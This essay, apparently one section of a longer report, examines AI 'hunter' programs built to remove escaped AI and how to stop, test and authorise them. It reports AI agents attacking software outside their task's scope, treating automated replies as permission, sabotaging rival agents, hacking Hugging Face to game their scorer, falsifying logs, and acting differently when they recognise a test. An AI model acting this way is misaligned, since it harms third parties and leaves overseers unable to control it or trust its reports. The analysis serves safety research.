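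In Zero Energy the agents had permission to attack the target. In September AISI reported a simulation to test whether agents would attack anything else. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, GPT-6 Astra had no real internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software other people rely on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the software was outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

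AISI then narrowed the instructions, limiting the test to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

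OpenAI's system card for Astra, the document that sets out the model's test results, reports that in browsing and office work Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings. The two sets of results can both be right, because a model may be careful with somebody's files and reckless when its task is to break into something. A hunter's behaviour when breaking into systems matters far more than its behaviour in office work.

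AISI thinks the main weakness of this experiment is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. An earlier set of tests is therefore useful, although AISI had not planned them for this purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks while connected to the real internet. In ten of those runs, in late July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

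In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented identities to vouch for the code, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when somebody challenged it in public. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

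The test conditions made the agents more likely to stray. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The programmer Simon Willison calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled the filters that normally block hacking. This is a fair criticism, but the set-up does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, since they also strayed in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

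AISI's conditions are closer to a hunter's than to a public chatbot's. The missing filters would be a good reason to discount these results for most products, but a hunter would have to work without filters, because a model that refuses to break into machines cannot hunt on them. A hunter would also need to reach the open internet, and its task might be nearly impossible.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a purpose-built hunter would stray, because its designers could train it to respect its limits, write those limits more carefully and block forbidden addresses with conventional software. AISI is also unsure how far the agents believed they were acting in the real world. Still, naming a target in a capable model's instructions may not be enough to make it leave everything else alone.

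AISI owned the machines, so it could end every run within an hour of the first alert. The operators of a hunter would lack that advantage. Even so, one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what remained. A hunter that deleted itself on command might similarly leave accounts and tools on thousands of machines.

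### When agents get in each other's way

A hunter would also meet other programs trying to do their own jobs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had conflicting tasks. The researchers started three copies of the same model, each on its own machine, and asked each one to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different programming language. No agent knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model they tested.

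With every model, agents given an ordinary office programming task ended up fighting each other. The agents quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and disguised their own programs as something harmless or as another agent's work. According to Anthropic, the sabotage included increasingly aggressive self-copying malware.

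With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to decide. Anthropic cautions that the strongest models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability did not simply make the agents more cooperative.

An AI hunter would probably get into such conflicts often. If several governments released hunters, or one government released several kinds, each might mistake the others for the enemy. Hunters would also clash with lawful security software, which on a well-protected machine would correctly identify the hunter as an intruder and try to remove it. A hunter that behaved like Anthropic's agents would take this as hostility and fight back, even though the software was only protecting the machine's owner.

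But the researchers had set up the conflict and given the agents no rule for handling it. Designers could give all their own hunters a shared sign so that they recognize each other, and could order a hunter to leave whenever it met lawful security software. An escaped AI could exploit that order by running such software, or something that looked like it, to keep hunters away.

Training hunters to be peaceable would not solve the problem either. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest between their programs, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. A hunter that reached a similar agreement with an escaped AI would have changed sides, though this may be a sensible way for colleagues to settle a dispute.

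Another Anthropic experiment, in which the agents were not hostile, more closely resembles what went wrong with Welchia, which did most of its harm through the traffic its many copies sent. Agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs accepted, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic explains that copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so many copies are likely to repeat one copy's poor decision. Thousands of identical hunters could overload a network in this way even if none of them broke a rule.

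### Ways to make a hunter stop

A hunter may stray from its task, so its operators need a way to shut it down that does not depend on its good judgement. Every available design can fail, either by leaving hunters running after their work is done or by stopping them while escaped copies remain.

| Design | How hunters could outlast their task | How they could stop too early |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Some hunters never receive the order | The target finds the switch and uses it |
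| Expiry date | A copy loses the date, or a machine's clock is wrong | The work takes longer than planned |
| Renewed permission | An automatic system keeps renewing it | The target blocks the renewals |
| Cap on copies | The cap limits numbers but not time | Hunters reach the cap before they can win |
| No self-copying | Operators keep releasing them | Operators cannot release enough |

A *kill switch* is an order that makes every hunter shut down. Vermeer worries that the escaped AI might find the switch and use it against the hunters. Cryptography can partly prevent this. The operators can sign the order with a secret key and give each hunter only what it needs to check the signature, so an AI that took a hunter apart would not learn how to forge an order. The AI could still look for a flaw in the signature check or steal the key from the operators. It could also trick them into sending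 a genuine order, perhaps by staging accidents that looked like the hunters' fault.

Some hunters could also miss the order to stop without any enemy interfering, because some machines will be switched off or disconnected when it goes out, particularly if a government has followed Vermeer's plan and restricted the internet. If the order reaches 99.9% of a million hunters, 1,000 are left, and they could return to a million in ten doublings. The operators would have to repeat the order for as long as any machine that once held a hunter might come back online.

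An *expiry date* avoids this because it works without a message. It limits how long a hunter can do harm but doesn't slow the harm down. Welchia's author set the worm to remove itself on 1 January 2004 or after 120 days. The first reports date from 18 August 2003, so even the earliest copies could have run until mid-December, and the worst of the disruption came within days.

Choosing the date is also difficult. In the earlier example with a million machines and a single late hunter, the hunters needed about 20 doublings to take half the machines, or about 18 hours at the faster copying rate and nearly eight days at the slower one. Designers who did not know the rate might allow ten days to be safe. At the faster rate, a faulty hunter would then have more than nine days to do damage after it should have finished. The same date must also apply to the whole population. If each copy instead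 deletes itself after a week but makes two new copies first, the number of hunters doubles every week.

An AI that controls a machine usually controls its clock too, and could set the clock forward to make a hunter on that machine delete itself. Designers could have the hunter check the date with a trusted server, but the hunter would then depend on messages again.

*Renewed permission* makes stopping the default. Each hunter runs only for a fixed period unless it receives a fresh, signed permit, so losing contact ends it. This is safer than a kill switch, but an escaped AI could defeat a hunter by cutting its connection. A longer period would make that harder but would also give a faulty hunter more time. At the faster copying rate, a hunter with a one-day permit could double 27 times before the permit ran out, enough to fill every machine it could enter. With a one-hour permit it would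 double about once, but a brief network failure could end the whole hunt.

The permits also work as a check only if a person who knows what the hunters have been doing can refuse to renew them. During a long campaign, officials would be tempted to let a computer issue them automatically. The hunters would then have an arrangement like Astra's, in which an automatic reply to every request leaves the decision to the agent.

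A *cap on copies* limits the number of hunters instead of their time. Designers can enforce it without a central count by giving the first hunter a budget of, say, 1,000 copies and having each hunter share its remaining budget with every copy it makes, so that the total never exceeds 1,000. The right cap is hard to choose. Under the clearing equation, hunters must outnumber vacant machines when the rates are equal, so 1,000 hunters would lose if there were 100,000 vacant machines. A cap high enough to win would offer little protection. Routine backups could also break the count, because restoring an old one would bring back a hunter along with a budget it had already spent.

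These designs work better together. A permit that lasts a day is much less dangerous if the hunter can make only a few copies in that time, and an expiry date would eventually remove the hunters that a cap leaves behind. But they would all stop the hunters before the work was done if the escaped AI could outlast the shortest limit. An AI that learned the expiry date could store a few copies of itself, wait, and restart them once the hunters had gone.

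### Sterile insects and hunters that cannot copy themselves

Biologists solved part of this problem with the *sterile insect technique*, which releases insects that cannot breed. A factory rears huge numbers of a pest and sterilises them with radiation. After their release, wild females that mate with the sterile males lay eggs that do not hatch. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. In 1954 American researchers used the technique to clear it from the island of Curaçao within months.

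The method becomes more effective as the pest becomes rarer. Suppose a population of 1,000 wild flies would otherwise grow fivefold each generation, and the factory releases 9,000 sterile flies each time. At first one mating in ten is fertile, so the population halves to 500. In the next generation only one mating in 19 is fertile, and the population falls to about 130, then to about ten, and then probably to none. The sterile flies die within weeks, and only the factory can replace them.

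A related approach makes survival depend on something that people supply. The British company Oxitec has released mosquitoes carrying a gene that kills their offspring before adulthood unless they receive an antibiotic. The company provides the antibiotic in its breeding tanks, and the offspring rarely find enough outside. This closely resembles renewed permission. In laboratory tests, however, a few per cent of the offspring reached adulthood without the antibiotic.

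The equivalent of a sterile insect would be a hunter that cannot copy itself, which operators would send to one machine or network at a time. They could end the hunt simply by sending no more hunters and letting those already out expire. DARPA's botnet agents came close to this design. Sterile flies work by wasting the pest's attempts to breed. Escaped AI copies itself without a partner, so these hunters would not have that advantage, and the last ten copies would be as hard to find as any ten before them.

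The Zero Energy result weakens the usual objection to hunters that do not copy themselves, which is that nobody could send enough of them. At $168 for each break-in, 100,000 break-ins would cost about $17 million, less than DARPA requested for its botnet programme in 2020 alone. The price might be higher against an AI that fought back, but Zero Energy was a whole hardened network, and many captured machines would be much easier to enter. Time is a more serious constraint. In the 15.4 hours that a median run took, an escaped population could double 17 times at the faster copying rate, though less than twice at the slower one. These hunters would therefore suit a population that copies slowly, or one that patching had already slowed down.

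### Copies that lose the stopping rule

Oxitec's surviving mosquitoes raise the question of how reliable a stopping rule must be when a hunter does copy itself. Suppose each copying has a small chance μ of producing a hunter that works normally but has lost its expiry rule. Its own copies would lack the rule too, so it would start a lasting lineage. After N copyings, the expected number of separate losses is:

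μN

If one copy in ten million drops the rule, making 100 million copies would produce about ten lasting lineages, and the chance of producing none is about 1 in 22,000. A single sweep of a million machines needs only about a million copies and would produce a lasting lineage about one time in ten. But a campaign that replaced the hunter on each of those machines every week would make 100 million copies in less than two years. To keep the chance of any lasting lineage in that campaign down to 1%, the designers would need an error rate of about one in 10 billion.

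These few lineages would hardly matter while the other hunters were running. On the expiry date, the hunters that kept the rule would delete themselves, leaving only those without it. If the empty machines were still vulnerable, ten hunters could occupy a million of them in about 17 doublings, or 15 hours at the faster rate. If the hunters had fixed the vulnerability before they left, the remaining lineages would have nowhere to spread, but somebody would still have to find them.

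The calculation applies only to hunters that change as they spread. Computers can copy a file exactly, and a hunter can compare a short mathematical fingerprint of each new copy with the original's, then refuse to start any copy that differs. With a modern fingerprint, the chance of missing a random error is too small to matter. The remaining danger is a flaw in the original, such as a mistake in its expiry rule. Every verified copy would share that flaw, so testing one copy thoroughly could find it.

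A hunter built around a language model could lose its expiry rule even if the model's weights never changed. Such an agent writes notes, tools and plans as it works, and could edit its own software if it had full control of the machine. An agent trying to finish its task might treat the expiry date as an obstacle, much as Anthropic's agents treated their rivals. The rule therefore has to be somewhere the model cannot reach. NVIDIA puts its safeguard on a separate chip for this reason, but a hunter on a stranger's computer would have no such chip. If the model stayed in the operators' data centre, as in the design based on Guan and colleagues' worm, the operators could enforce the date by turning the model off.

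Exact copying also can't stop people from deliberately removing the rule. The beetles reached the flycatcher partly because some people who wanted them there carried them. A captured hunter would be valuable to a criminal, or to a government that wanted to enter foreign computers, and either might remove the expiry date and release it again. APHIS could threaten to fine Americans who moved beetles, but it would be much harder to deter someone who could copy a hunter in secret and release it from another country.

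## What can be tested before release, and who could authorise it

A hunter could escape while its designers are still testing it. Biologists face the same risk, because they have to handle a live control agent before they know whether it is safe. They manage the risk with quarantine, outside review and permits.

### How a control agent gets a permit

The international standard for this work, ISPM 3, belongs to the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty under which countries cooperate against plant pests. According to the IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2025), the standard covers agents that can replicate themselves, such as predators, parasites and disease-causing organisms, and lists the responsibilities of governments, importers and exporters. The IPPC took from 2000 to 2005 to agree the current version.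 Another revision is at an early stage, according to the IPPC's *Draft Specification for ISPM* (2026).

The standard gives guidance, and national law determines who may release an agent. A well-documented example is Australia's approval of a virus to control wild rabbits, which compete with sheep for pasture and destroy native plants. An earlier virus had killed millions of rabbits, but the population became resistant, and by 1995 there were an estimated 300 million, according to CSIRO, the national science agency. *Rabbit calicivirus* (O'Brien and Thomas, 1998) describes how the replacement virus went through the approval process.

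| Stage | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| First study | Ministers agreed to investigate the virus, which was spreading through Europe and Asia | 1989 |
| Quarantine | Researchers imported it into a high-security animal laboratory | 1991 |
| Safety tests | They gave it to 33 other species and found no infection in any | From 1991 |
| Field trial | They tried it on wild rabbits at an island quarantine station | From March 1995 |
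| Public comment | The government received 472 submissions; 78% supported release and 9% opposed it | Before September 1996 |
| Authorisation | Ministers approved the virus for use against rabbits | September 1996 |
| Release | State agencies began releases at what became more than 700 sites | From October 1996 |
| Monitoring | Agencies tracked rabbits, predators and plants at more than 60 sites | After release |

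Australia's Biological Control Act of 1984 requires ministers to consider the pest and the agent separately. They must first be satisfied that the pest does harm and that reducing it would do more good than damage. They must then compare any other harm from the agent with the harm of leaving the pest alone or controlling it another way. A review of this kind might have foreseen the tamarisk beetle's harm to the flycatcher. For an AI hunter, the first assessment would include the harm to people who unknowingly relied on the escaped copies.

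CSIRO had planned to release the virus in 1998, nine years after ministers first agreed to study it. The tamarisk beetle took 15 years from the start of research to release, and the earlier rabbit virus took more than 30. A government could not wait nearly that long after an AI escaped, so it would have to complete most of the procedure beforehand.

### The escape from Wardang Island

The rabbit virus spread before anyone had authorised its release. Laboratory tests could not show how it would spread among wild rabbits, so researchers moved it to outdoor pens on Wardang Island, about four kilometres off South Australia. They knew insects could carry the virus and used traps and sprays against them.

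MLA's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996), which reports CSIRO's investigation for the livestock industry, links the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September 1995. Warm weather from 18 to 20 September brought out more insects. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues, 2014) reports that the virus spread between pens on 23 September. Blowflies trapped just outside the quarantine area the next day carried the virus. CSIRO ruled out the project's staff as carriers.

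The trials had begun in the southern autumn, so their first months probably gave little warning of what flies could do in spring. McColl, Merchant and colleagues (2002), in *Evidence for insect transmission of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus*, found that the number of bushflies on the island rose about a thousandfold during the trials. (CSIRO found no virus on the bushflies it tested, only on one species of blowfly.)

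Staff found the first infected rabbit outside the quarantine area on 29 September. They killed most of the island's rabbits with poison and gas and by destroying their burrows, but the virus had probably reached the mainland by 1 October. By 22 October, it was at two places more than 300 kilometres away. Officials had a plan for this emergency, Operation Garter, but *Australia's War against Rabbits* (Effler, 2015) says it failed. *The Initial Impact of Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease on European Rabbit Populations* (Mutze, Cooke and Alexander, 1998) reports that rabbit numbers fell by 95% in November at one site in the Flinders Ranges where counts were already under way.

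New Zealand's government decided in July 1997 not to introduce the rabbit virus, but it turned up there in August. A farmer had allegedly smuggled it in from Australia. According to Effler, other farmers then mixed infected rabbits in kitchen blenders and spread the result on carrot bait. Ministers authorised the release nearly a year later, when the virus had already been released across much of the country.

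The virus did not escape during about four years in a secure laboratory, but it escaped from the island trial in about six months. The outdoor trial was more informative because it exposed the virus to real weather, burrows and flies, but the flies also carried it off the island.

### Escapes from AI tests

In 2026 AI companies had similar failures with tests of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what its models could do. The agents had no internet access and no permitted way to contact each other, but they could fetch software from a shared internal server, which had a limited internet connection. They used this server to exchange messages and to get out.

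METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

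OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded the shared server. The security team rebuilt it and let testing resume, without understanding what the agents had been using it for. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

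The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet through another company's test environment and entered a real organisation's systems. A configuration mistake had left the environment open to the internet, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier. The earliest case dated from April and went unnoticed until Anthropic found it in late July.

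Three cases in 141,006 runs is a poor estimate of how often a model would misbehave if it could, because most of the runs presumably had no route to the internet. For somebody planning to test a hunter, it matters more that two leading AI companies wrongly believed their tests were sealed.

An accident with a hunter could also be much harder to end. OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what was happening, but a hunter that carried its own weights and copied itself out of a test would itself become an escaped AI population.

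### What a sealed network can establish

The safest test of a hunter would use a network with no physical connection to anything else. Designers could plant copies of a known model there and check whether the hunter finds them, whether the machines still work afterwards, how much traffic each hunter creates and whether it obeys an order to stop. Nobody should release a hunter that fails such a test, for example by ignoring a stop order on a network of 50 machines.

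Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, partly because real machines vary so much. The rabbit virus killed 98% of the rabbits that researchers infected in the laboratory. In the field, O'Brien and Thomas report obvious disease at 48% of 785 release sites and none at 24%, with the rest unknown. Part of the reason, according to Schwensow and colleagues, is that many rabbits in cooler, wetter districts already carried a harmless relative of the virus, which partly protected them. Similarly, an obscure security program could unexpectedly block a hunter, or the hunter could crash old hospital software. DARPA planned to use 10,000 simulated networks for its botnet agents, but simulations contain only the kinds of machine that their designers thought to include.

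O'Brien and Thomas conclude that researchers can assess an agent's safety directly before release but its effectiveness only indirectly. The claim about safety is too optimistic for biology, given what happened with the thistle weevil, and even more so for an AI hunter, because lawful software changes every week and much of it is private.

Designers also can't test a hunter against its real opponent, which doesn't exist yet. They could have a current model resist the hunter, but a real escaped AI might be a newer model and might have spent weeks learning from earlier attacks. A realistic test would also put two dangerous systems on the same network, and either could get out.

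A small test can also miss behaviour that appears only in large groups, as it could with Welchia's traffic. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. METR found that they cooperated to reach goals none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI thinks this habit came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

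Designers also need an accurate record of each test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, although all the examples it saw were small. METR's investigation was also limited, because three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with more than 1,000 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The designers of a hunter should therefore keep its logs on equipment it cannot reach, and allow much more time to read them.

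### Models that recognise a test

Tests in a sealed network do not reliably show how a hunter will behave after release if it acts differently when it thinks it is being watched. Being caged in quarantine may also change an insect's behaviour, but the insect does not try to work out what the researchers hope to see, as AI agents sometimes do.

OpenAI calls this *metagaming*, meaning that a model reasons about how its training or testing works to score better. Once the July agents had internet access, some of them read the published description of their test. They concluded that the scorer would check how they had found the answer as well as whether it was right. Most already had the right answer by cheating, so they looked for ways to make their methods appear legitimate, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to do so. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the answer,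 so the extra effort didn't raise their scores.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, but they still changed their behaviour to match what they thought it would reward, and some tried to alter the evidence. A model with a more accurate picture of its test would be harder to catch.

Anthropic's three models made a different mistake, believing they were still in a simulation when they were inside real organisations, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Paganini adds that they reacted differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. A hunter that made this mistake might be careless with a real hospital because it thought the hospital was invented. Telling a hunter that every machine is real would not help much if it had been told the same thing in hundreds of tests.

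Suppose a hunter breaks its rules in a share q of the missions it believes are real. It recognises a share r of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see violations in this share of their tests:

q(1 − r)

If the hunter breaks its rules in 1% of real missions but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, the testers will see violations in only 0.1% of tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, they would need about 3,000 tests, instead of the 300 they would need if it recognised none. If it recognises every test, they won't see a violation however many tests they run.

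Nobody measured r in these incidents, and its value for one model may be a poor guide to its value for the next. AISI had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which may have detected that its supply chain targets were simulated. Testers could reduce r by building tests from recordings of real networks, or by hiding test machines among real ones. The second method would work better, but the tests would no longer run on a sealed network.

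### Whether partial testing is better than improvising

Supporters of hunters can reply that no test is complete, and that a government with nothing ready will improvise something worse. This is a good argument, because a hunter written in a few days during a crisis would have all the weaknesses described above, plus ordinary bugs that a month of testing on a sealed network would have exposed.

The rabbit virus supports the argument in one respect. Before it escaped, researchers had spent several years testing whether it infected other animals, working in their most secure laboratory. The escape was therefore embarrassing but not the disaster it might have been with an untested virus. Even so, the study of whether it could infect people appeared only in 1996, after the virus had spread across several states.

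Designers of a hunter could follow the same order. They could first test the part that decides whether a program is an escaped copy. This part does not need to break into anything or copy itself, so testing it on a huge collection of lawful software would carry hardly any risk. They would add offensive skill and self-copying last, and if the first part failed, they would never have to build the rest.

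But preparing a hunter creates risks that improvising does not. A finished hunter can leak, as the virus did, or be stolen. New Zealand's government could not keep the virus out by refusing it once a neighbouring country had it in the wild. Officials would also be more tempted to use a hunter they had already paid for, even if patching and disconnection were working. The argument for partial testing is therefore strong for the recogniser, which authorised defenders could also use, and much weaker for a complete hunter that spreads.

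### Who may enter a stranger's computer

Huang (2014), in *Proposing a Self-Help Privilege for Victims of Cyber Attacks*, finds that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against breaking into computers, covers nearly all computers and probably gives victims no right to hack back, even in self-defence.

In practice, the government has sometimes tolerated companies breaking into hackers' servers. After hackers stole information from Google in 2009, the company secretly gained access to a server in Taiwan that they had used to hide their location, and learned that they had also attacked at least 33 other companies. Huang argues that Google may have broken criminal law and that the government implicitly approved. He thinks this legal uncertainty discourages responsible companies from acting and from telling others what they find.

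He proposes giving victims a limited right to counterattack in urgent cases, which would let defenders remove infections from the computers in a botnet. He would not leave this to government agencies alone, because they have limited resources and may not know why an attack matters until the victim has investigated it. Members of Congress introduced similar bills in 2017 and 2019, but neither passed.

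Huang's argument is somewhat persuasive for escaped AI. The developer would know the model best and might be the only organisation able to recognise its weights. But because its containment had just failed, the developer would also have a strong interest in removing the evidence quickly. A court or an agency should at least have to approve the developer's plan.

Attackers usually work through computers that belong to innocent people, as Huang stresses, and many of these owners have not been negligent. A right of counterattack would therefore harm some people who did nothing wrong. This might be acceptable if a victim enters one machine that is attacking it. But a spreading hunter would enter thousands of machines that had attacked nobody, so even a generous version of Huang's proposal probably would not cover it.

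A government has more room, because the same act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. The authority for that work has to come from another source, such as the warrants the FBI obtained against botnets. Those warrants concerned machines that were already infected, and a judge would have much less reason to let software pass through clean machines to reach targets that nobody had yet identified.

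### Borders and damage

American authority would not cover the hunter's copies abroad. ISPM 3 can assign duties to exporters and importers because somebody normally carries a control agent across a border in a package. Once an agent spreads by itself, the first country to release it has in effect decided for its neighbours. Tasmania chose not to release the rabbit virus, but the virus was there by December 1996. Australia's procedure partly allowed for this, because federal, state, territory and New Zealand ministers had to agree unanimously before the process could begin. No comparable body exists for a program that could reach every country in a day.

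Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without permission is always unlawful. France has said that a state's cyberattack on French systems breaches its sovereignty, while Britain has questioned whether international law contains a separate rule against breaching sovereignty. In an emergency, a government could plead *necessity*, but it would have to show that the hunter was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it did not seriously harm other countries' essential interests.

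The United States would struggle to show that its action was "the only way" if patching or disconnecting machines might also have worked. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, and other countries might say that the United States did so by failing to regulate the company that lost control of the AI. Even if the plea succeeded, it would not settle who pays for the damage.

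Damage would be likely, and some of it would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Australia's trade in wild rabbit meat, worth A$9.1 million, almost stopped after the rabbit virus escaped in 1995. Ministers did not weigh the trade's losses against the virus's benefits until a year later. American law already lets the owner of a hacked computer sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or for interference with property. But the owner would have to prove that the hunter, and not the escaped AI, caused the damage, and foreign owners would also have to overcome the immunity that governments usually have in court.

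Several organisations could share the blame, too. When Claude models got out through another company's test environment, Anthropic said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A hunter might involve a model developer, a contractor and two or three agencies, and they might not all be as willing to take responsibility. A government could avoid much of this problem by promising in advance to compensate anyone the hunter harmed. The promise would also give it a financial reason to test the hunter properly.

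### What officials chose in a simulated crisis

RAND's exercise gives some idea of how these decisions might go under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former US government officials. Each group played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

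The response participants wanted depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response needed in the second week.

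Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Releasing a hunter is not such a measure, because if the United States did so before it knew the cause, Chinese officials would find American software breaking into Chinese computers during a crisis and would have no good reason to believe that it was looking for an AI.

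The Hugging Face attack suggests that attribution can take more than a week even in favourable conditions. The agents began their main attack on 11 July, and OpenAI connected them to it on 20 July, although they ran on the company's own computers and left extensive records there. An escaped population could keep multiplying during such a delay.

Once participants knew an AI was responsible, every group wanted to attack it, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so far. They asked for a detailed plan, rules of engagement for this kind of opponent, and faster ways to analyse AI models, possibly with help from the companies that build them.

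All four groups wanted to counterattack, which makes it more likely that officials would use a hunter if they had one, whether or not its testing was complete. This evidence is limited, because four short exercises cannot predict what a real government would do and the scenario did not offer participants a hunter. Officials could more easily refuse to use one if they had agreed beforehand what evidence they needed and who could say no. All four groups also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis. The two governments could then at least warn each other before either released anything that might cross the other's border.
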